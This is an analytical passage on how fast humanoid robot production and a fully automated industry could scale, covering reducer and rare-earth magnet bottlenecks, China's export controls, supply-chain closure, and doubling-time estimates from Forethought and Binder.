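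A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The simple design that Denain and Rivière use has six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. The supply of a third type, the strain wave reducer, which fits into wrists and fingers, would be enough for a million. Robotic arms and other machines already use many of these reducers, so the real limit is lower. Hands with many separately driven fingers could triple the number each robot needs.

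This limit can rise much faster than the limit on advanced chips. Reducer makers work to micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already expanding and cutting prices. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times. Their estimates for yearly production rates at the end of 2030 are:

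| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Market forecasters, who do not assume a sudden breakthrough, expect far fewer humanoids. IDC forecasts just over 750,000 in 2030, 50 per cent above its previous forecast, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

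### Could car factories make a billion?

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, arrives at a figure at least a hundred times higher than Epoch AI's plausible range. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years. The calculation uses weight:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots

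The 50 per cent is a guess at how much capacity would survive the conversion. Todd expects buyers for that many robots because costs in many industries fall by about 20 per cent each time production doubles. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to around $10,000. In the year to the first half of 2026, shipments rose more than fivefold. Todd's rule would suggest a price fall of about 40 per cent, but the average price fell by only about 20 per cent, to just under $30,000. However, makers may have kept some of the savings as profit, and the mix of robots changed.

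The two estimates differ mainly in how many robots they assume a car factory could make. By weight, the capacity for one car is enough for about nine robots. Denain and Rivière instead use floor space. They estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, while a car plant makes about 0.1 cars. At roughly one robot per car, all the world's car plants could make around 80 million robots a year. Help from AI does not explain the gap, because neither estimate includes it. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones.

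Floor space is probably the better guide, because workers still have to fit and test every joint, however light. But the estimate of 0.09 relies on one plant, Agility's RoboFab in Oregon, and assumes that the plant will reach 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 robots a year, while it now makes 150 to 500.

Todd also mentions only briefly that parts could run short. Making a billion humanoids of Epoch AI's design a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. The longer period explains some of the remaining gap. If production reached 10 million at the end of 2030 and kept growing at Epoch AI's accelerated rates, it would be between 120 and 300 million two years later, assuming reducer makers could keep up.

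One reader replied to Todd that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers and one missing part can stop the line. The reader thought humanoids were more like surgical robots or chip-making equipment than cars, and expected the move from laboratory to factory to take 20 years. The point about suppliers is strong, but the forecast already looks too pessimistic. AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

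Other readers objected that people would still want cars, and that a robot has far more motors and joints for its weight than a car. Todd replied that converting half the factories would still give half a billion robots, which answers the first objection but not the second. Another reader suggested that batteries for a billion robots would take ten times the world's current lithium production. That seems too high, since at two kilowatt-hours each, the robots would need about as many batteries as the world makes now. One commenter, more optimistic than Todd, thought a wartime effort could multiply output tenfold each year, but none of the cases in Epoch AI's table grew even half that fast.

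### The path to ten million a year

Ten million humanoids a year is at the top of Epoch AI's plausible range and about 150 times the current rate. Assembling that many would take around 110 million square feet of factory space, slightly more than Musk has announced for Terafab's main plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

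Tesla's plans for its car plant in Fremont, California, point to the top of that range. Tesla expects to create 12,000 jobs and make a million robots a year there (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla shares first look at Optimus pilot production line in Fremont Factory*), so making ten million would take 120,000 workers. RoboFab expects to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet, and at that density the factories would need nearly 800,000 workers. China could find that many fairly easily, but in the United States they would be about 6 per cent of all manufacturing workers. AI-directed human labour would help, because most of the jobs need little training.

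Parts would be harder. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to show how much more of each part the world would have to make, assuming no other industry needed any.

| Part | Output needed for ten million humanoids, relative to today's |
|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 10 times |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 7 times |
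| Lead screws and ball screws | 4 times |
| Servo motors | 2 times |
| Batteries, at two kilowatt-hours per robot | 1 per cent |

To grow twentyfold in three years, reducer output would have to multiply by 2.7 each year, almost exactly as fast as American fighter production grew in the Second World War. A firm with better software could need fewer reducers. Most factory floors are flat, so many robots could have wheels instead of legs and would not need reducers for hips, knees and ankles. Better control software could also let robots work with simpler hands.

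### What a converted car plant provides

Converting car plants to make robots is most useful in the West, where it saves more than a year over building new factories. An American car plant can change its whole assembly line in six to ten months, and the firm gets a building, a power connection and perhaps an experienced workforce. In China, builders can put up a new factory in about the same time. But at Epoch AI's figure for output per unit of floor space, making ten million robots a year would take up nearly all the floor space of America's car plants, so the country would have to import its cars or build new factories anyway.

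Tesla is the first large test. It built its last Model S and Model X in Fremont on May 9, 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026), and planned to convert the line to its Optimus humanoid in four months. Converting the line seems to have been easier than producing the robots. Musk has since warned that production will be "extremely slow at first", according to EVANNEX, a Tesla accessories seller, which says Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts and no established supply chain. Tesla had aimed to build 10,000 of the robots in 2025, and in January 2026 Musk admitted that none was doing useful work, Electrek reports. Headlines from early December 2026 at HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* give 2027 as the year Optimus will ship.

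### If growth stalled

The table shows how long production would take to reach ten million a year from the third-quarter rate of 64,000.

| Doubling time | Example | Time to ten million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Fastest case for quadrupeds after a surge in demand | 3 years |
| 7 months | Humanoids in 2026 | 4.5 years |
| 1 year | Roughly IDC's forecast to 2030 | 7 years |
| 3 years | Average for all types of robot | 22 years |
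| 8 years | Robotic arms | 60 years |

Robotic arms show how a stall could happen. Manufacturers were already making them in large numbers in the 1990s, but output then levelled off until Chinese factories began buying them in the 2010s. The arms worked well, but only where the same movement was useful thousands of times a day.

Humanoid production could stall sooner if buyers ran out of uses for the robots. In the first half of 2026, about 69 per cent of humanoids went to research and education, performances, and centres that collect training data. According to Counterpoint Research, manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). A theme park that buys 300 robots is unlikely to buy 300 more every year.

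Total shipments could keep rising for a year or two after the industry begins to stall. Repeat orders from factories would be a better sign of lasting growth, especially if the buyers had already worn out their first robots. Investment by reducer makers would be another, since they must buy new machines well before anyone can ship the extra humanoids.

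## Materials, machine tools and parts that must be bought from others

A firm that built its own robots would still have to buy the magnets, bearings and gears inside them, and the machines that shape the metal. An industrial system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and machines that it can make for itself. A village that builds houses from its own timber but buys the nails has high closure, yet it can't build a house if the nail merchant refuses to sell.

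For the same reason, a robot factory with 95 per cent closure is far from independent. Suppose it makes everything in its robots except the magnets. If the supplier stops delivering, the factory uses up its stock and then produces no robots at all, rather than 5 per cent fewer. Growth also increases the amount it has to buy. A 100-tonne system that makes 95 per cent of its parts by weight must buy 5 tonnes to double in size, and about 2,560 tonnes for its tenth doubling.

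### A factory on the Moon

*1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) gives the results of a 1980 NASA summer study in which researchers tried to calculate closure for a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. The factory would start with 100 tonnes of equipment, dig up lunar soil and make another 100 tonnes of equipment each year. To be fully closed, it would have to make every kind of part it contained, in large enough numbers and fast enough.

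A machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own, which may also have to be bought or made. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same design, explain that the list of parts stays finite only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. The full list is twice as long as the original if that average is 0.5, and ten times as long if it is 0.9.

The researchers also calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to get enough of each chemical element:

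R = O / (E × I)

Here R is the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of machine, O is the element's share of the machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of the element that the factory extracts, set at 93 per cent. Lunar soil is 13.2 per cent iron, so a machine that is 60 per cent iron needs about 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so a machine that is 1 per cent copper needs about 750 kilograms.

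With the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, full closure took 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The team's design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. With either set of elements, 14 kilograms or less was enough for more than 90 per cent closure, so most of the digging was for the last few per cent. The researchers suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth as "vitamins". Freitas and Zachary give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely examples.

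This calculation covers only the weight of the elements. It does not show that the factory could turn silicon into a working chip, and an element that makes up a thousandth of a machine's weight counts for only a thousandth of its closure, even if the machine cannot run without it. An AI firm on Earth would have much richer ores and could buy what it lacked. A design with fewer materials comes much closer to closure. That is the most useful result for such a firm, because better software could redesign the machines.

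### The suppliers behind one motor

The motor in a humanoid robot's shoulder contains copper wire, thin sheets of special steel, ball bearings and permanent magnets, and turns a set of precision gears. The strongest magnets are made of neodymium, iron and boron, with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them working when hot. Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium are rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine.

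The IEA's *Rare earth elements* describes how ore becomes a magnet. A mine crushes the rock and concentrates the useful minerals, and a chemical plant dissolves them to get a mixture of rare earths. The elements are so alike chemically that a separation plant has to pass the mixture through many stages of solvent extraction. Other plants turn the separated oxides into metal, and the metal into alloy powder. The magnet maker presses the powder, bakes it into a solid, cuts and coats it, and magnetises it.

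Each of these plants has suppliers too. Processing copper, lithium and rare earths, for example, requires sulphuric acid. The acid is made from sulphur, and half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which closed during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. China then curbed its exports of the acid in May, according to the IEA. This shortage could have reduced a motor maker's output even if the company bought no acid itself.

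The bearings come from a different set of suppliers, who use machine tools (machines that cut, grind or shape metal) to grind steel balls to within a fraction of a micrometre of a perfect sphere. Many machine tools cut with tungsten carbide tips, and they also contain motors, magnets and bearings. A firm therefore needs bearings to build the machines that make bearings, and would have to buy the first ones from someone else.

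Some suppliers are also far from any factory the firm might own. In a debate with Cotra about self-sufficient AI, Lee points out that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs, since nobody would develop a special robot for each of thousands of obscure products. Even if Cotra is right, the firm would need permission to send its robots to such sites.

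### Who makes the scarce inputs

The rare-earth figures in the table are the IEA's, for 2024. The others are approximate.

| Input | Main producers |
|---|---|
| Mined magnet rare earths | China, 60 per cent |
| Refined magnet rare earths | China, 91 per cent |
| Rare-earth magnets of the kind used in powerful motors | China, 94 per cent; Japan, about 5 per cent |
| Tungsten | China, about 80 per cent of mining |
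| Battery cells | China, over three-quarters |
| Graphite for battery anodes | China, over 90 per cent |
| Machine tools | China, about a third; Germany and Japan, over a quarter together |
| Main computer memory (DRAM) | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, about 90 per cent together |

China is the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracks, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). Its share of rare-earth refining fell slightly in 2025, as plants in the United States and Malaysia produced more. For most other minerals, the leading refiner's share rose.

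For memory chips, an American firm has more reason to worry about price and its place in the queue than about an embargo, because Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean and Micron is American. Ordinary machine tools are easier to find, since many companies make them, but the most accurate ones come mainly from Japan, Germany and Switzerland. Machine tools could still delay a fast expansion. Binder, who expects an automated economy to grow very quickly, says the machine tools needed to build more robots are already in short supply.

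A factory can be highly automated without making all its own parts. Freitas and Zachary describe a plan by Fanuc, a large Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers, for a factory near Lake Yamanaka where robots would make other robots with only 100 people supervising. Robots have built robots there for decades, but Fanuc still buys precision gears from other companies.

### What happened when China restricted exports

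On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply that month. Within three weeks Musk said the magnet shortage was affecting Tesla's Optimus robot, and in May Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week. Other carmakers in the United States and Europe also slowed or stopped production, according to the IEA. China had restricted rare-earth exports once before, in 2010, when prices rose as much as tenfold.

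Chinese officials then granted licences, and exports recovered over the following months. But buyers kept paying extra for magnets from outside China, and by spring 2026 dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

Many magnet makers tried to replace the restricted elements with holmium, another rare earth. In October 2025 China announced controls on holmium and four other elements, and on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology. It suspended these controls in November 2025 after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. A year later it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licence rules of April 2025 are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

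China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, even as it limited sales to the United States and Japan (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). The United States received 512 tonnes in August, 13 per cent less than a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). Japan received 111 tonnes in July, less than half as much as a year before, but 212 tonnes in August, so a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

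Tungsten carbide is a clearer case. News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* reports that by July, China had sent Japan none for six months in a row. China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that China's exports of unwrought tungsten to Japan in August were 94.7 per cent lower than a year earlier. Japan makes some of the world's best machine tools, so a long shortage there could eventually affect factories in other countries.

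A firm's customers can also affect what it can buy. China has suspended its general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but still forbids sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). An AI company that supplied robots to the armed forces might lose access to Chinese materials even while the general ban is suspended.

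### Four ways to respond

A buyer that fears losing a supplier can stockpile, find other suppliers, redesign the product or recreate the industry. The table gives a real example of each.

| Response | Example | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Huawei, before the United States cut off its chips | Under two years | About $23 billion of inventory at the end of 2019 |
| Use several suppliers | Japan's support for the Australian rare-earth miner Lynas | About two years to first production | $250 million |
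| Redesign | A Honda hybrid motor with no dysprosium or terbium | In cars six years after the 2010 shortage | Unpublished; Japan's whole programme started with about $1.2 billion of public money |
| Recreate the industry | MP Materials' magnet factory in Texas | Nearly three years from groundbreaking to trial magnets | About $700 million planned, including refining |

Stockpiling is the quickest response, and it can be cheap. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's imports of magnet rare earths, from oxides to finished magnets, for about $200 million a year. But a growing firm uses up its stock sooner. If its use doubles every year, a stock that would last one year at today's rate runs out in about nine months, and a three-year stock runs out in about nineteen months. Huawei's stock sustained it for a while, but its consumer sales still fell by about half in 2021.

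Japan's experience suggests that using several suppliers reduces the risk but does not remove it. Lynas helped to cut China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60, but Japan was still exposed when China tightened its export controls in January 2026. A second supplier also does not help if it buys from the first. For example, a German magnet factory that gets its alloy from China would have to stop production soon after China stopped exporting.

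Redesign can lastingly reduce the need for rare earths. Japan now uses 30 per cent less rare earth in total than it did in 2010. A firm with a cognitive lead could probably do better, since it could test thousands of motor designs in simulation. However, rare-earth motors use 20 to 40 per cent less energy than ordinary ones, and weaker magnets make a motor heavier. The extra weight would matter in the wrist of a humanoid, though hardly in a robot arm bolted to the floor. The supplier can also restrict the substitute, as it did with holmium.

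Recreating the magnet industry takes longest. The MP Materials factory was designed to make about 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year at first, while China exported 57,000 tonnes in 2025. If a humanoid needs 2 kilograms, the low end of the IEA's range for an electric car's motor, 1,000 tonnes would be enough for 500,000 robots. Ten million robots a year would need 20,000 tonnes. That is about 1,700 tonnes a month, more than three times what the United States received from China in August.

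Special equipment is a large part of the delay. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) says that only one company outside China supplies the machines for an important process that makes magnets resist heat, and that these machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. Orders for some other equipment can take several years. After delivery, engineers still have to adjust the process until the product passes customers' tests. AI would not make the furnaces arrive sooner, but it could help with this adjustment, because the missing knowledge includes data on how the elements separate and practical experience of making magnets to a customer's specification.

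The IEA estimates that supplying all the magnet rare earths needed outside China by 2035 would take about $60 billion of investment. Anthropic raised more than that in a single share sale. An AI firm could therefore afford to recreate this industry, but it would have to start years before it needed the magnets. Magnets are also only one of its problems. The firm could try to save time by putting its factories in China, close to the suppliers, but the Chinese government would then have power over the factories as well as the parts.

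### Could a firm survive a sudden break?

Davidson considers this problem for countries in Forethought's note on whether one could outgrow the rest of the world. No country can make every essential product, and the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that the United States already produces more than half of world output and suddenly stops all trade. Output might fall to a third of its former level everywhere, so the American share would stay above half. The loss could be brief if the economy was already growing very fast. The threefold fall is illustrative and was not estimated from data.

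The argument is much weaker for a firm. Davidson's United States can accept the break because everyone else suffers equally. If a firm with 1 per cent of world output lost its suppliers, it might shrink to a third of its size while the rest of the economy was barely affected. A firm whose AI had become essential to its suppliers would be an exception, since they would also lose a great deal by cutting it off.

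A firm would also have bills to pay. A third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $5.7 billion, almost exactly what it spent on computing alone in the second quarter. But a firm's income would probably fall more slowly, because existing computers and robots keep working after deliveries stop. The firm would first stop growing, then shrink as machines wore out and spare parts ran short.

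Recovery time depends on how fast the firm can grow without its old suppliers. If output falls to a third of its earlier level, it has to double about 1.6 times to recover. That takes 19 months if output doubles every year, but more than six years if it doubles every four years. A firm that had just lost its source of magnets or memory chips would be unlikely to manage the faster rate.

Davidson thinks gradual separation is more plausible, and it is also more plausible for a firm. The firm could keep trading while it replaced one supplier after another, so its output would grow more slowly but never fall. However, suppliers would have to keep selling to the firm while it made itself independent of them. China's controls on rare-earth processing equipment, now suspended, show that a government can object to sales that help buyers become independent.

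### Why a cheap part can stop a factory

Binder is much less worried about materials. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its costs would do little to slow growth, and the Earth has enough minerals for a far larger economy. This is a good answer to concerns about the cost of ore, but it does not help a firm whose supplier refuses to sell at any price.

Suppose a factory has magnets for only 40,000 robots but all the other parts for 100,000. The robots don't work without magnets, so it can finish only 40,000. The missing magnets would have cost $12 million at $100 a kilogram, less than 1 per cent of the $1.8 billion that the 60,000 unfinished robots would have sold for at $30,000 each.

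The IEA estimates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car, but that China's October 2025 controls, if fully applied, could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is about a thousand times the value of the rare earths sold worldwide. The $6.5 trillion figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it counts the whole value of the affected products, and in 2025 China granted licences before most factories had to stop.

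The difficulty remains in Binder's model, because the model assumes that each industry keeps using the same mix of inputs. Losing any one input therefore stops production, however little that input costs. The economy in the model keeps growing because every industry keeps supplying the others, and a single firm can't count on that.

Binder's point is stronger over a longer period, though. If an input is a tiny part of the final cost, buyers can pay five or ten times the usual price, which gives other companies a good reason to build new plants. A restriction on a cheap part is therefore more likely to delay a firm by several years than to stop it for good, although those could be the years in which it has a cognitive lead.

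A firm's scarcest parts show an outsider how independent it has become better than the share of parts it makes itself. The important questions are how many months the firm could run without each one, and whether a second supplier's version already works in finished robots. If a firm built more robots every year while its imports of magnets, bearings and machine tools fell and its stocks of them did not shrink, it would have done something no country has managed so far.

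## How fast an automated industry could grow, and what would slow it

An industry that made its own machines, parts and robots could grow faster than any economy ever has, because it would never run out of workers. Today a second factory needs a second workforce, and the number of workers in a rich country hardly grows. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment, according to Binder. If factories also made the robots that ran the machines, their owners could set off an industrial explosion by putting most of the output into more factories and robots, which would build still more.

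How fast an automated industry could grow depends on how long it takes to produce a copy of itself. Nobody can measure this yet, but Forethought and Binder have made three estimates, all of about a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder and another researcher with suggesting one of its two methods.

### Comparing what factories make with what they cost

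American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, because manufacturing is about a tenth of an economy then worth some $26 trillion.) If manufacturers made nothing but new capital, they would need 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years, to double their stock. Using new machines as soon as they were built would shorten the doubling time to about 17 months, although some of the output would have to replace worn-out machines.

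Forethought also adjusts for the time it takes to build complex factories, often more than a year, and for labour, which the calculation leaves out and which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. But robots would probably cost less than workers, and automated factories could run day and night. Forethought expects these advantages to more than offset the labour costs. It then assumes that superhuman AI managers would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to roughly a year or less.

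That last step uses the same estimates of better workers and better-run firms that looked too optimistic for existing factories. The gains researchers measured in customer support and Indian textile mills multiply to a factor of only about 1.3, which would shorten two years to about a year and a half.

Manufacturers also buy electricity, ore, transport and buildings from other industries, and those industries would have to double as well. A power company needs much more capital than a car maker for each dollar of output. An estimate based on manufacturing alone therefore probably overstates how fast the whole system could grow.

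### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Forethought's other estimate starts with a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock could do three times as much, and Forethought assumes that good AI direction would double this again, so the robot's work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that does the work of a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, and calculates that it would pay for itself in six weeks.

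The number of robots could not double that fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose $20,000 of the $100,000 price goes toward the factory, and the maker spreads the factory's cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the industry would need a complete new set of factories every year, and would have to pay for each set in one year instead of ten. Each new robot would then cost $280,000 ($80,000 plus $200,000 for the factory), which is more than an existing robot earns in a year. Earnings would just cover costs if the number of robots doubled about every 13 months.

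Forethought raises its estimate to one to two years, partly for this reason and partly because building factories in weeks would be expensive. It then lowers the estimate back to about a year or less, because cheap AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's current price.

The calculation assumes that robots keep earning what people earn now. The first thousand might, but a hundred million robots would compete with each other and push down the price of their work. Fast payback is therefore good evidence that companies would want to buy robots, but weaker evidence of how quickly industry could make them. Forethought gives this method less weight than the other. It also concludes that the initial doubling time would be "a few years", which is more cautious than its one-year estimates. Single products have grown at a similar pace before, with production of solar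 panels, smartphones and electric cars at times doubling about every two years.

### An economy with two industries

Binder's method covers every industry at once. A small example shows how it works.

A hypothetical economy consists of a steelworks and a machine shop. Both use the same kind of machine, which includes a robot to operate it and never wears out. Each year, a machine in the steelworks makes 2 tonnes of steel, and a machine in the shop uses 2 tonnes of the previous year's steel to build one new machine. The economy starts with 241 machines and 200 tonnes of steel.

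| | Machines at the start | Steel at the start | Machines in the steelworks | Machines in the shop | New steel | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 241 | 200 tonnes | 141 | 100 | 282 tonnes | 100 |
| Year 2 | 341 | 282 tonnes | 200 | 141 | 400 tonnes | 141 |
| Year 3 | 482 | 400 tonnes | | | | |

After two years the economy has exactly twice as many machines and twice as much steel. It grows by about 41 per cent a year, and no other way of dividing the machines would sustain faster growth. If the owner always put half the machines in each industry, growth would settle at about 37 per cent, because part of the shop would stand idle for lack of steel.

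The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general version in the 1930s. De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi (2012), in *Von Neumann's growth model*, describe a closed system in which every good comes from the previous round of production, and doubling all the inputs doubles all the outputs. The maximum growth factor, ρ, is the largest number for which the output of every good is at least ρ times the amount used as input. With x machines in the steelworks and y in the shop, the conditions are:

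Machines: x + 2y ≥ ρ × (x + y)

Steel: 2x ≥ ρ × 2y

Each machine in the shop counts as two on the output side because the old machine remains at the end of the year alongside the new one. At the maximum, both sides of each condition are equal, so the steel condition gives x = ρy. Substituting this into the machine condition gives ρ² = 2, so ρ is about 1.41.

The example also shows why a breakthrough in one industry may not help much. If each machine in the shop could build two machines a year from 4 tonnes of steel, growth would rise only from 41 to 50 per cent, because the owner would have to move machines out of the shop to make enough steel.

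### The calculation for the United States

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the maximum growth rate if every worker were replaced by computing and, for physical jobs, a $30,000 robot. It uses input-output analysis, which treats each industry's purchases from the others as the inputs needed to make its product, like the 2 tonnes of steel per machine in the example. The analysis covers 398 of the 402 industries in the full version of the 2017 tables behind Binder's electricity forecast, and adds government records of the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

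A growth rate g, compounded continuously, gives a doubling time of 0.69 ÷ g. The table uses this formula to convert Binder's growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
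| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Owners consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The factor in the last row has the largest effect. It depends on how patient the owners are, and economists can only guess at that for an economy like this one. Binder argues that competition would push countries and companies to reinvest most of what they made.

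Robots would make up only 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy. Construction would make up almost 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent now, and machinery 17 per cent, compared with 1 per cent now. The tables in the series show that, with plants running day and night, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18. This contradicts Binder's article, which says that even such a rise would not change the growth rate significantly.

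Similar calculations for other rich countries give doubling times of about one year in France, 1.4 years in Japan and 1.8 years in Germany if labour is free, so the result is not unique to American industry. Oil could run short, since building an economy four times as large would use most of what remains. At the costs Binder expects for 2030, running everything on solar panels and batteries would raise the doubling time to about a year and a half.

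The figures for purchases and equipment in the tables are measurements, although officials had to estimate some of them. The growth rate comes from a model that assumes robots can do every job at the given price. Even 398 industries are too few to show a single firm's difficulties, because one row of the table may combine an ordinary machine that many companies sell with a special one that only one company can make. The model lets output grow as long as the row's total grows, so it cannot show a factory waiting for a part it cannot replace.

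### Why the first doubling would take longer

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has many restaurants, houses and shops, but makes few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how the country would shift to the right mix. In the model, people keep consuming what they consume now, and a planner invests the rest of what the economy produces.

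The planner first expands the industries that make machines and metals, which are small today and double within months. De Martino and Marsili explain the general rule in *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*: after an initial period, the best long-run path is usually the path of fastest expansion.

Binder uses energy production to judge when the economy as a whole has doubled, because everything needs energy, and electricity production is slow to expand. If the planner can invest up to half of all output and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years. If investment is limited to 30 per cent of output and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Even with no delays and no limit on investment, the first doubling takes 2.4 years.

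Binder finds that taking apart existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most. Americans own about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of these are in use or, like houses, contain little that a factory needs.

The timetable is optimistic because it assumes that every job can be automated from the first day and that nobody invests in the wrong things. It may be pessimistic because it starts from today's economy, when companies would probably build many robots and power plants before AI could do every job.

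A single firm could avoid some of the slow start by buying steel and machine tools that would otherwise go to others. In a simpler version of the model, the rest of the economy supplies an automated sector with goods worth a fixed share of national output each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13 per cent, total output doubles in about five years. If it is only 0.1 per cent, output doubles in about twelve years. In the United States, that smaller share is about $30 billion a year, which one rich company could spend. The hard part would be building a sector that could do everything for itself, which is a starting assumption of the model.

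### Why growth might speed up later

Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. An experience curve describes this by saying how many times production has to double before the cost halves. If that number is k, the cost after n doublings is

C = C₀ × 2^(−n/k)

where C₀ is the cost at the start. The studies that Forethought collects put k at 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries and 2 to 10 for energy. If robots and everything needed to make them cost half as much, the same industry could make twice as many, so its growth rate would double.

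Suppose an automated industry first doubles in size in a year, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings in size. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. These nine doublings make the industry about 500 times as large in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after one to five doublings in size. At five, the nine doublings take seven years, and at one, they take just under two.

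Using these measured curves this way is risky. Production in the past usually took years to double, which gave engineers time to run experiments and wait for better materials. Costs may fall less per doubling if each doubling takes only a few months. Forethought's figure of 3 for the whole economy also comes from a study that counted research spending instead of units produced. Some parts of the system, such as buildings or power lines, may improve more slowly than robots, which would hold back the rest, as in the machine shop example.

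Growth could also speed up without any new technology. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that better use of known methods would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. An automated mine would not need offices, meals or vehicles with cabs. Its owner might also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because durability is worth little when the industry doubles within a year.

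Some of the best methods might be old. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment, and Binder calculates that its maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. If robot labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty robots may be a better investment than a modern one with five, because it ties up less capital. Binder is fairly confident about the savings from removing offices and less confident about the others. The effect of mixing methods from different decades in one economy is the hardest to check, because few goods have stayed the same for seventy years.

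Forethought uses animals to estimate how fast self-copying machines could ultimately multiply. In good conditions, two fruit flies can become about 200 within eight days, and a rat population can double in six weeks. Forethought concludes that such machines might one day double in days or weeks. Flies prove that a complicated object with a brain can copy itself quickly, but the analogy to industry is loose. Flies grow on food that other organisms have already made, and they do not have to smelt metal or print chips, so their growth does not prove that an industry able to make everything else could also copy itself quickly.

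| Estimate | Doubling time | What people have measured | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, from factories | About a year | Output and capital of American manufacturing | Other industries are as productive, and AI manages far better than people |
| Forethought, from robots | About a year | Wages and robot prices | Robots can do any manual job and keep earning today's wages |
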